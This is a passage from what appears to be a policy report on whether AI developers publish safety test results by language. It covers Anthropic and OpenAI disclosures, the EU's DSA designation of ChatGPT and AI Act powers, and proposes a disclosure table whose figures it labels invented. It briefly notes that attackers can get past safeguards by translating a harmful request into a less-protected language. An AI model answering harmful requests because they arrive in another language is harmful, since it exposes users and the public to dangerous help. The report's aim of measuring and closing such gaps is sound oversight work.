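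OpenAI has published detailed results for less widely supported languages before. For GPT-4o in August 2024, OpenAI worked with outside researchers and speakers of Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba to test reading comprehension and reasoning. On one test, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 in English and 6.1 in Amharic, and GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English and 42.7 in Amharic.

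Those tests measured ability, including truthfulness, but not whether the models declined harmful requests. A model that barely understands Amharic may be harmless because it cannot give a usable answer. As its Amharic improves, it becomes more useful to people with both good and bad intentions, so improvement is a reason to test its safety again. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that much work remained on evaluations for underrepresented languages and their dialects.

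### A proposal modelled on social media reports

Two years before these cards appeared, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and Princeton proposed a more systematic approach in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). They suggested that developers of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models, publish regular reports similar to those of social media companies. The researchers wanted to establish the practice while the industry was young, because social media platforms had started reporting only after public pressure over surveillance, censorship and harmful content.

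Social media transparency reporting began in 2010, when Google published figures on government requests. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published transparency reports, but new voluntary reporting by the major platforms then declined steeply. The DSA partly reversed that decline by making reports compulsory. Bommasani and colleagues praised the detail of the first compulsory reports, citing X's, which showed far more moderators for English than for languages such as Bulgarian, Italian and Polish.

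X's English figure covered its whole team, which made the gap look larger than it was. Bommasani and colleagues recognise that social media reports often leave out the methods behind their figures.

They based their design on six principles. Three follow the better social media reports, which put the information in one place, organised it around set questions and explained the context. The other three address common weaknesses. Someone other than the company should decide what the report includes, all companies should use the same measures, and each should explain how it calculated them.

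Anthropic introduced results for each language in its system cards and later dropped them, and nothing in the format required it to keep them. Companies also publish system cards whenever they release a model, so the cards do not form the kind of regular series that let the European Commission notice X's missing languages.

For the contents, Bommasani and colleagues used the 100 items of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how they build their models, how the models perform and how people use them. Ten major developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 in 2023. Fifty-seven of the items appeared in none of the six government policies, including laws and voluntary codes, that the researchers examined. The EU's AI Act covered the most items, with 30.

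One of their examples concerns how often users break a company's rules, including violations the company does not detect. The researchers suggest borrowing a method from social media and having people check a random sample of conversations. Doing this for each language would require reviewers who can read it, and the developer would have to protect users' privacy.

Parts of the proposal survive in other forms. The 2025 edition of the Index includes Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures item by item. For example, Anthropic received a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, based on a passage in one of its system cards about web pages, contractors and other sources. The total score can help readers compare companies' overall openness, but it cannot show whether a developer publishes safety results for Hindi or Polish.

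Anthropic has also filed a transparency report on a website run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In several answers, such as those on privacy and copyright, Anthropic refers readers to its own transparency pages or to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The report follows a standard set of questions, but readers still have to search several documents for details.

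### Why developers might not publish results by language

Bommasani and colleagues say developers may withhold information because of the cost of producing it, legal liability or competition. They recommend that developers keep an empty field in the report and explain why it is empty. The DSA's template similarly distinguishes a blank from a zero. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explains the missing breakdown where it describes its main safety tests.

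Cost is a good explanation for testing seven languages instead of 42, but it does not explain why Anthropic combined the results for languages it had already tested. The company must have had the separate answers to calculate the average.

Anthropic may have thought the separate figures were no longer very useful to readers. In February it found minimal differences between languages in how Opus 4.6 handled harmful requests, and the summary of the Mythos Preview card reports the same for that model. That would be a reasonable argument for a shorter table if the results had stayed close to perfect, but it is weaker for Fable 5.1, whose combined unsafe rate without a system prompt was about fifteen times that of Opus 4.6 in February. The tests had also changed, so not all of that increase was due to the model.

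Liability and competition are plausible reasons for any developer not to publish safety results by language. If a company published a much higher unsafe rate for Korean, a Korean user who suffered harm could cite it in court as evidence that the company knew of the problem. A rival that published nothing would avoid both the lawsuit and the bad publicity. Common disclosure rules would remove the competitive disadvantage, but not the legal risk.

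Developers could also argue that disclosing the languages in which their models are less safe would help attackers. OpenAI cited safety as well as competition when it withheld GPT-4's size and training data. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, companies agreed to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities only where that was responsible. The argument is strongest for tests involving biological weapons. It is much weaker for an overall unsafe rate, because anyone with a translation tool can try the same request in ten languages. When a company withholds that rate, users who lack the curiosity or skill to run such a test learn the least.

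### A missing result can hide a working safeguard

A developer's filters can work in languages that are missing from its cards. In the AIR-BENCH Live test, Anthropic's filters blocked every harmful request to Claude Opus 4.8 in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, although none of those languages is among the seven in the cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Fable 5.1.

A published result does not prove that a safeguard works for everyone who speaks the language. Anthropic's low unsafe rate in Arabic comes from single requests, and the card does not name the dialect. That rate cannot show how Opus 4.6 would respond to a Moroccan who writes in Arabizi, or to someone who becomes suicidal over a long conversation. Anthropic tested long conversations with Fable 5.1, using another Claude model to play the user, but its description of the test does not mention any languages.

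Outside tests can reveal some of these gaps, but they usually measure the model and its filters together. A researcher who sends Fable 5.1 a harmful request in Hindi may see that it was blocked but not whether the model or a filter blocked it. If only the filter did, the model could still be unsafe in Hindi, leaving the filter as users' only protection. Anthropic can test each layer separately. It reports the recall of its cybersecurity classifiers for different kinds of attack. Recall for each language would show whether the classifiers also recognise those attacks in Hindi.

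## What EU law already lets regulators demand from AI providers

Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their safety results for individual languages private unless a law obliges them to hand them over. Two EU laws could do so. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission moved ChatGPT into the strictest tier of the DSA. Since 2 August it has also been able to enforce the 2024 AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Neither law makes a developer publish safety results by language, but both let regulators ask for them, and under the AI Act the Commission can test a model itself.

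### ChatGPT's designation leaves out the language figures

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE because OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Until then, the only VLOSEs were Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI's reported figure has risen quickly, from 120.4 million in October 2025 (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*) to 185.6 million a year later (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*). The stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, around the turn of the year.

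On the same day, the Commission designated the discussion site Reddit (57.2 million users) and the gaming service Roblox (46.6 million) as very large online platforms (VLOPs). Both companies will have to report how many moderators they have and how accurate their automated moderation is for each official EU language. ChatGPT has nearly three times as many users as Reddit, but OpenAI will not have to report either figure by language, because Article 42(2) covers only VLOPs. The Commission's reporting template likewise applies its language rows only to VLOPs.

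Lawmakers probably had link-based search in mind. In 2022 a search engine mostly linked to pages other people had published, so it had far less to moderate than a social network. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so that reasoning fits it poorly.

Treating ChatGPT as a VLOP would still leave part of this gap open. The DSA defines content moderation as work on illegal or forbidden content that users provide. ChatGPT's users provide prompts, files and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that they can share), but the model writes the answers. A VLOP report could show how many reviewers who read Polish OpenAI employs to check shared GPTs, but not how often ChatGPT helps someone who asks in Polish how to build a weapon. The template has no row for the second figure, which matters more for a chatbot.

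The designation adds one useful figure, the number of users in each Member State. Article 42(3) requires search engines as well as platforms to publish it, whereas OpenAI's help page gives only an EU total. The figure for Estonia will show how many people there use ChatGPT's search function, but not how many of them write in Estonian, Russian or English.

### What OpenAI already reports about language

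OpenAI already had to publish DSA reports before the designation. Article 15 requires most online intermediaries, apart from small ones, to describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. In the matching section of its DSA Transparency Report for 2024, OpenAI describes an improvement to its moderation classifier but gives no error rate.

OpenAI runs a version of this classifier on shared conversations and GPTs. It reports that the model it announced in September 2024 scored 42% better than the previous one on an internal test and improved consistently across 98% of the languages tested. The new model also did better in Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, French and three non-European languages than the old one did in English.

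These figures are hard to interpret. A classifier gives each text a score, and the company acts on texts that score above a cut-off it chooses. A lower cut-off catches more violations but also more harmless texts. OpenAI's measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision at every level of recall into one number between 0 and 1. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.20 to 0.28 or from 0.65 to 0.92, and OpenAI does not give the starting value. It also does not give its cut-off, so readers cannot work out how many violations the classifier misses in practice.

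The language claims have similar gaps. OpenAI does not say how many languages it tested or which ones did not improve. If it tested 50, the missing 2% is one language, which could be Maltese or Swahili. The comparison with the old model's English score shows that Polish improved, but not how far it still trails English.

OpenAI filed its 2025 report in the common template. The accompanying *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does not mention languages. In it, OpenAI explains that it leaves a field blank when the requirement does not apply. The language rows do not apply to OpenAI.

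OpenAI also asks for official communications in English. If an authority writes in another language, OpenAI runs the message through internal translation tools and replies in English. A Hungarian regulator complaining about an answer in Hungarian therefore depends on software to translate the slang or ambiguous phrase that caused the problem. Tamil moderators who received machine-translated posts had the same difficulty.

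### Risk assessments have to consider language

Outside its reporting rules, the DSA's clearest reference to language is in Article 34, which does apply to search engines. Article 34(1) requires VLOPs and VLOSEs to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Under Article 34(2), companies must also consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", even those that concern only one Member State.

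That wording is binding and, unlike the reporting template, is not limited to official languages, so a company should also consider Arabic, Turkish, Russian or Catalan if many of its EU users write in them. According to a College of Europe policy brief, the DSA recognises that risks differ with language, but its transparency rules mostly follow the official languages of the Member States.

The duty is also vague, because Article 34 does not specify which languages a company should test, what it should measure or whether it should publish any numbers. OpenAI could run the same 500 requests in all 24 official languages and report each result, or it could just write two paragraphs about its commitment to users everywhere. The Commission could object to the two paragraphs, but it would have to argue that they are not a diligent assessment.

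Past reports suggest that companies tend to describe their safeguards in prose rather than give figures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first round of assessments lacked specific data, metrics and methods. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), which covers the three rounds from 2023 to 2025, concluded that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency in their current form. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which concerns elections and public debate, asks the Commission to clarify what methods it expects. If companies rarely measure how well a safeguard works overall, they are unlikely to have published how well it works in a particular language such as Latvian.

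Companies began publishing the 2026 assessments in the autumn. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, built a searchable library of them and compared 12 services on four topics other than language: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Readers can use the library to compare companies on language, but its search matches exact words. A search for "Slovak" would miss a passage about "local market expertise" and return one that only lists Slovak among the languages of a help page.

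The 2026 reports show companies applying Article 34 to chatbots. According to Scott and Jahangir, Google added risks concerning people who turn to AI when thinking about suicide and users who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Once a company has identified such a risk, Article 34(2) gives regulators a reason to ask whether the safeguard works equally well for a suicidal person who writes in Greek.

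The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, publishes a yearly report on the most prominent risks. The second edition (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) draws on the published risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, and names AI chatbots as a concern for minors' mental well-being. It describes companies' safeguards without judging whether they are good practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first edition, criticises the Board for not examining how prominent each risk was across services or Member States. A problem that affected only Lithuanian speakers would be hard to spot in a report of that kind.

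Even so, companies have a reason to take the assessment seriously, because a poor one can be an offence in itself, even before anyone proves that the service caused a particular harm. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online shop Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its site. The decision came about two years after Temu's designation. A case against OpenAI on the same timetable would end in the second half of 2028. By then, the company would probably have replaced every model involved.

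If an assessment reveals a weakness, Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. If a model gives dangerous advice in Slovak, for example, the company might add more Slovak examples to its safety training or use a better Slovak classifier. It must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Refusing every sensitive question in Slovak would reduce the dangerous advice but would be hard to defend, because Slovak speakers would lose access to information that English speakers can get.

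### Audits, researchers and information requests

Each VLOP and VLOSE must pay for an annual independent audit of whether it has met its DSA duties, including the duty to consider linguistic aspects. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that auditors examined 19 services in 2024 and reached at least one negative conclusion about 18 of them. In the latest round, FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking the age of all its users and rated it non-compliant. An auditor could similarly reject a ChatGPT risk assessment based only on English tests, though it would need people who read other languages to run its own tests.

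OpenAI must send its risk assessment to the Commission and to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, when the assessment is complete, but the public may have to wait much longer to see it. Article 42(4) lets a company delay publication until three months after it receives its audit report. The services that the Commission designated in April 2023 published their first assessments about 19 months later. If OpenAI takes as long, its first assessment will appear in spring 2028.

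Companies can remove confidential information from the published version, but the European Commission has explained that they must justify each removal and cannot declare a whole assessment confidential. OpenAI might remove unsafe rates by language, arguing that they help attackers, but that is a weak reason to hide an overall rate. The Commission and the Irish regulator can still see the full version and request the supporting documents, which the company must keep for at least three years.

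Article 40(4) also lets researchers approved by a national regulator obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. A team could ask OpenAI how often its classifiers flagged conversations in each official language and how often a human reviewer later disagreed. No outside test can produce those figures. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

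The early record is discouraging, at least in Germany, where applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests the regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. Requests for ChatGPT data also raise harder privacy problems than requests about public posts, because people tell chatbots things they would not publish. Counts by language would avoid most of these problems, since researchers would not need to read any conversations. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data that is already public on a service. That includes millions of posts on Facebook, but most ChatGPT conversations are private.

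The Commission's own information requests are more powerful. It used one in 2024 to ask X about its missing moderators, and from the turn of the year it can send one to OpenAI under the same rules. Article 40(3) also requires a VLOP or VLOSE to explain, on request, how it designed and tested its algorithmic systems and how they work. The Commission could therefore ask for the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate in every language OpenAI tested. If OpenAI had never tested Slovenian, it would have to say so, because an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

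But OpenAI publishes no language tables like X's, so the Commission would have to think to ask the question. Slovenian users would learn the answers only if the Commission chose to release them.

### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

All these DSA powers depend on what the Commission designated. It named "ChatGPT" but counted only users of the search function, 159.1 million people. Vermeulen and Lemoine of the Brussels consultancy AWO, who had proposed ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier, point out that these users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. Many conversations involve no web search.

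On a narrow reading, the new duties cover only answers for which ChatGPT searches the web. The Commission has drawn a similar line before, designating Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages. But the line is harder to draw inside a single conversation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, ChatGPT searches when a user asks it to or when the system determines that a search would help. If a Romanian user asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, the answer might fall under the DSA's strictest rules when ChatGPT looks up a web page, but outside them when it relies on what the model learned in training. If ChatGPT searched less often in Romanian than in English, Romanian users would get less legal protection.

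The broad reading relies on Article 34(1), which covers risks from a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. The European Commission seems to want to keep this option open. In its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and claims powers over the functions behind it and, "where applicable, any related system".

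The broad reading makes more sense for safety across languages. The same kind of model, with the same safety training, writes the answer whether or not ChatGPT has searched first, so a company cannot sensibly assess how that model handles a Romanian question about suicide in one case and ignore the other. OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers both the chat interface and the search function, listing them as separate services. The report does not settle which reading is correct, because it concerns duties that apply to services of almost any size, but it shows that OpenAI can report on the chat function under the DSA.

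The Commission's position has changed since 2023. Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations* quotes an official who expected future AI legislation to cover systems such as ChatGPT. The official said the DSA would matter where such a system was combined with a service like Google or Bing. The Commission has since applied the DSA in this way to X's built-in chatbot, Grok, which it has been investigating since January 2026. It went further with ChatGPT by designating the chatbot itself.

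The legal basis for the designation is the DSA's broad definition of a search engine. Under that definition, users can enter a query in almost any form, and the service returns results "in any format" in which related information can be found, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) defends the designation on this ground, arguing that the law should look at a service's function and that a written answer can serve the same purpose as a list of links.

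In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is both a search engine and an online platform. The DSA sorts intermediaries into services that transmit information, services that store it temporarily and "hosting services" that store it for users. An online platform is a type of hosting service, but the law does not place search engines in any of the three groups. Lorente and Gardhouse would treat search engines as hosting services too, which would allow a single service to be a hybrid of search engine and online platform.

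The strongest case for calling ChatGPT a platform rests on its store of GPTs. Someone who publishes a GPT there makes it available to a potentially unlimited number of people, which is how the DSA defines dissemination to the public, whereas an ordinary chat reaches one person. If the Commission accepted this argument and enough people used the store, Article 42(2) would require OpenAI to list its moderators by language. But OpenAI's help page gives a user number only for search, so outsiders cannot tell whether the store is close to the threshold of 45 million users. Even if OpenAI had to publish the moderator figures, they would describe the moderation of shared material and leave out nearly all of ChatGPT's output in private chats.

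### The AI Act's duties for model developers

The AI Act regulates the model behind a chatbot, so its duties don't depend on whether the chatbot is a search engine or a platform. It also covers companies outside the DSA's strictest tier, such as Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude the Commission has not designated. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

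Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the type of input and output (such as text or images), the origin and main characteristics of the training data, and the computing power and energy used. The list does not mention languages, so a developer could describe a model's input as "text" without stating which languages the model can handle safely.

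The AI Act places further duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It puts a model in this class if its capabilities are among the most advanced, and presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, try to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Annex XI requires the documentation to include the evaluation results but again doesn't mention languages, so a company that had tested its safeguards only in English could file complete documentation of those tests.

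Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give companies that build products on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. If a developer knows that its model gives unsafe answers more often in Polish, that is a limitation for a Polish bank that wants to use it in a customer service chatbot. OpenAI has a form that EU customers can use to request documentation under the Act. The bank might get information this way that the public cannot, but a developer that had never tested its model in Polish would have no results to share.

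Developers can use the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. The transparency chapter comes with a standard documentation form. Signatories of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, and that they should keep checking whether their safeguards work.

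The chapter does not list languages that developers must test, but regulators could use its reference to the state of the art to argue for multilingual testing. Government institutes have tested models in ten languages, and Anthropic has published separate results for seven. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum has warned of weaker safety in low-resource languages. A developer that tests a dangerous ability only in English in late 2026 would find it hard to argue that this is the state of the art.

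The argument is strongest for the risks the Code concentrates on: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a filter blocks questions about nerve agents in English but not in Bulgarian, an attacker anywhere can translate the question into Bulgarian, so the weakness affects everyone. Bad advice to a suicidal Bulgarian teenager fits the Code less easily, because it mostly harms Bulgarian speakers. The DSA explicitly covers that kind of harm, but only on designated services. A Bulgarian who confides in Claude may therefore have no protection under either set of rules.

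The DSA may also limit what regulators can demand under the AI Act. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that is not binding in itself) covers models embedded in a VLOP or VLOSE. If a company follows the DSA's rules on risk for such a model, it is presumed to have fulfilled the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI might cite this passage if the Commission asked about the same Romanian safety tests under both laws. It would have a weaker case for models that it sells to other companies, since those models are not part of ChatGPT.

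In November 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the AI Act. The package would remove some obligations for "small mid-caps", companies slightly above the size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. The leading model developers are much too large to qualify.

### The one row about languages

The AI Act leads to one public statement about languages, in the training data summary that every developer of a general-purpose model, including open models, must publish. In January 2025, the AI Office (2025) presented a draft form for developers to describe the "linguistic, regional, demographic and other relevant characteristics" of the data. The final form has a separate row for languages but no longer explicitly mentions regional or demographic characteristics.

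The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that companies building products on a model can use the summary to judge how diverse its data is, and to take measures to protect non-discrimination and linguistic and cultural diversity. To protect trade secrets, however, the Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of data sources, and it asks for the total amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges.

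OpenAI's answer shows how little information this can produce. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) describes the data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages and others from around the world, but names no language except English. It also reports that the model learned from more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. If Maltese made up 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens, that would still be 100 million tokens. OpenAI could call this substantial and a Maltese reader might disagree, but the summary doesn't give enough information to settle the question.

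Exact percentages would still reveal little about safety. The summary has to cover all stages of training, including safety training, but its row on languages describes the data as a whole, and safety examples are a tiny part of that. A million safety examples of 500 tokens each would total 500 million tokens, or 0.005% of a 10-trillion-token training set. Even if all of them were in English, the overall language percentages would barely change, so a developer could truthfully report that 3% of a model's training text was Polish when none of its safety examples were.

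OpenAI also says it uses AI-generated data for languages and tasks where specialised training data is scarce, and lists safety among the purposes of such data. This data could include safety examples in Estonian or Irish, but OpenAI does not name the languages.

OpenAI dated the summary 30 July 2026, more than seven months after it released GPT-5.2 in the EU and three days before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and demand changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission expects accurate and comprehensive answers but lets developers limit some of them to what is relevant and practicable to obtain. The Commission could ask OpenAI to name the official languages it meant. It would be harder to justify demanding percentages, because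 the form asks only for a description.

### What the Commission can ask for and test itself

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance, so it is not limited to what developers choose to write in a form. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It could ask for the language of every safety test, the result for each language and the error rate of the AI judge. Unlike the DSA's information requests, this power covers Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

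Article 92 also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the independent scientific panel that advises it, or when the information from a developer is not enough to judge compliance. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The experts could then send the same requests to the model in all 24 official EU languages, with and without the company's filters. Outside researchers usually cannot separate the effect of the filters from the model's own behavior.

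The EU has some practice at this because it took part in the ten-language test led by Singapore. The hard parts are finding people who can label the answers in Maltese or Irish and justifying the exercise. The AI Office cannot evaluate a model just because the results would interest the public. A gap between languages would have to be relevant to a legal duty, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks.

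If the AI Office found a serious failure, the Commission could use Article 93 of the AI Act to require the developer to fix it, and could also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. The Commission has had these powers for only four months. The Act does not require the Commission to publish test results by language, so a developer might correct a weakness in Bulgarian without Bulgarian users learning of it.

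The table sets out which of the powers in the two laws could produce figures by language, and who would see them.

| Power | Whom it binds | Can it produce data by language? | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators and accuracy by language (DSA, Article 42(2)) | VLOPs, but not ChatGPT | Yes, for 24 languages, but only on the moderation of users' content | Public |
| Accuracy of automated moderation (DSA, Article 15) | Most online intermediaries, including ChatGPT | Only if the company adds it | Public |
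| Users in each Member State (DSA, Article 42(3)) | VLOPs and VLOSEs | No, by country only | Public |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (DSA, Articles 34 and 35) | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Must consider linguistic aspects, but need not give figures | Regulators; public after possible redactions |
| Independent audit (DSA, Article 37) | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Yes, if the auditor tests for it | Regulators; public after possible redactions |
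| Researchers' data access (DSA, Article 40(4)) | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Yes, if the regulator approves the request and the data exists | Approved researchers, who can publish findings |
| Information requests and explanations of testing (DSA, Articles 40(3) and 67) | VLOPs and VLOSEs | Yes, if the Commission asks | Regulators |
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI) | Developers of general-purpose models, except some open ones | Only if the developer includes it | AI Office on request; customers get a part |
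| Training-data summary (AI Act, Article 53) | All developers of general-purpose models | A description of languages, without required figures | Public |
| Model evaluation and risk reduction (AI Act, Article 55) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Only if the developer tests several languages | AI Office |
| Information requests (AI Act, Article 91) | Developers of general-purpose models | Yes, if the Commission asks | Commission |
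| Evaluation by the AI Office (AI Act, Article 92) | Developers of general-purpose models | Yes, in whatever languages the AI Office tests | Commission, which may publish findings |

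## A language-by-language disclosure for AI models and how to check it

EU regulators can ask AI developers for safety results by language, but no law sets a common form for publishing them. The DSA's template for platforms is an obvious place to start. It would need considerable changes, because some of its rows barely apply to AI models and developers can measure things that platforms cannot.

### What carries over from the DSA template

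The number of moderators per language is a poor model for what AI developers should disclose. When a platform hires a Slovenian-speaking moderator, only Slovenian posts get more attention. An AI developer usually offers the same model in every language, and safety training in English also has some effect in Slovenian. A developer with no Slovenian speakers might therefore have a safer model in Slovenian than a developer with 50.

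Developers still need people who read Slovenian to test the model and check the AI judge, so a useful headcount would cover the native speakers who do this work. B2 proficiency, which the European Commission accepts for moderators, would be too low.

Platforms also report how many moderation measures they took in each language, with and without automation. The chatbot equivalent would be the number of conversations its filters blocked. That number would be as ambiguous as the platforms' figures, so this row is not worth copying.

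Precision and recall suit the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. Overall accuracy would be as uninformative for them as it is for platforms. The Commission's instructions for the template's free-text part list better measures, such as the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the software flags. Platforms may also describe how accurate their human reviewers are. The equivalent for a model is the error rate of the judge that labelled its answers.

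Developers have a major advantage over platforms because they can give a model the same 600 requests in Slovak and Danish. A platform has to measure recall in the two languages on different posts.

A developer could report the share of conversations in each language instead of the DSA's user numbers by country, which don't reliably show which languages people use. The timing would also have to change, because platforms report every six months and a developer may release several models in that time. Developers could publish test results with each major release and update the figures on use and incidents twice a year.

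The European Commission's rules on revisions are worth keeping. A platform that corrects a report must mark the new version, explain the changes and keep every version public for five years. It must also explain any substantive change in how it calculates its figures. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it replaced separate results for seven languages with a single combined result.

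### A sample disclosure

The table below shows what a developer might publish about a chatbot in three of the EU's languages. All figures are invented. The last column gives each row's source, and rows marked "new" do not come from any published proposal.

| | English | Polish | Maltese | Origin of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of EU conversations | 20% | 7% | 0.05% | Published proposal |
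| Harmful requests tested | 3,000 | 1,000 | 300 | New |
| Unsafe answers (95% interval) | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 2.0% (1.2–3.1%) | 4.0% (2.1–6.9%) | Existing practice |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | Existing practice |
| Answers on which the AI judge and native speakers disagreed | 4% | 6% | 15% | Existing practice |
| Classifier precision | 93% | 88% | 70% | DSA template |
| Classifier recall | 90% | 81% | 45% | DSA template |
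| Native-speaking testers | 60 | 6 | 1 | New, adapted from the DSA's headcount |
| Incidents that users reported in six months | 2,000 | 600 | 0 | New |

The first row adapts a proposal in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* that platforms publish how much content there is in each language, how much work their moderators can handle and how common harmful content is. Anthropic has published figures on unsafe answers and over-refusals by language, and the government institutes in the Singapore-led joint exercise published how often their judge disagreed with people.

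In this example, the model is almost certainly less safe in Maltese than in English. It may be no less safe in Maltese than in Polish, because the Maltese test was small and the two intervals overlap. The model also refuses more harmless requests in Maltese, so less caution alone does not explain its errors in that language.

The zero for Maltese incidents probably isn't reassuring, because the developer would have received about five reports if Maltese users had reported incidents at the English rate. Perhaps the reporting form exists only in English, as Facebook's once did for people in Myanmar. A developer should also list the languages its reporting form is available in.

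Developers should report the unsafe rate both for the finished product and with the filters off, so readers can see whether users depend on a single safeguard. A row showing how common harmful requests are in each language would also help, but people would have to read a random sample of private conversations to fill it in.

Measuring language use raises smaller privacy problems. Software can identify the language of a conversation and add one to that language's total without storing anything about the person. Counting conversations also avoids having to recognise the same person on several devices. Trujillo and colleagues report that Google gives privacy limits on such tracking as a possible reason for overcounting YouTube's users. Very small totals could still expose a minority in a particular place, so developers should publish totals for the whole EU and round the smallest ones.

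### Ratios that compare a language with English

A table with nine rows and 24 languages is hard to take in. In *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) suggest several summary measures for platforms that use large language models as moderators. Both work on safety or policy at technology companies.

Their simplest measure is the F1 parity ratio:

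F1 parity = F1 in the language ÷ F1 in English

In the sample table, the classifier's F1 is 55% in Maltese and 91% in English, so the ratio is 0.60. Mukherjee and Mathew warn that the ratio is useful only for similar models, tasks and test sets. For example, the classifier behaves identically in the first section's imaginary languages A and B, but its F1 would be 0.63 in A and 0.66 in B because violations are more common in B.

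Another of their measures, the equalized odds ratio, avoids this problem. It compares recall and the false positive rate separately and keeps the worse result:

equalized odds ratio = the smaller of (lower recall ÷ higher recall) and (lower false positive rate ÷ higher false positive rate)

A value of 1 means the classifier treats both languages equally. For languages A and B the result is 0.99, which correctly indicates nearly equal treatment. But the ratio does not show which language is treated worse, and it exaggerates small differences. False positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% give a ratio of 0.5, the same as recall of 40% and 80%. Mukherjee and Mathew consider perfect equality practically impossible and recommend the measure only as a rough guide.

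Both ratios can also improve because a model's English results get worse. Grok gave more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali, and a ratio based on those results would make Bengali look like a success. Developers should publish the underlying rates, which anyone can use to calculate the ratios.

Two of the other proposals concern users' experience. The first compares how often appeals succeed in a language with how often they succeed in English. Mukherjee and Mathew note that this comparison can hide problems if few English appeals succeed or if people don't know they can appeal. It would suit suspended chatbot accounts better than refusals, since users will probably rephrase a question the model refuses. The second counts content wrongly removed because it mixes languages or uses unusual spelling. Developers could adapt it by testing models on harmless requests in Arabizi or Tamil written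 with Latin letters.

### How many requests a test needs

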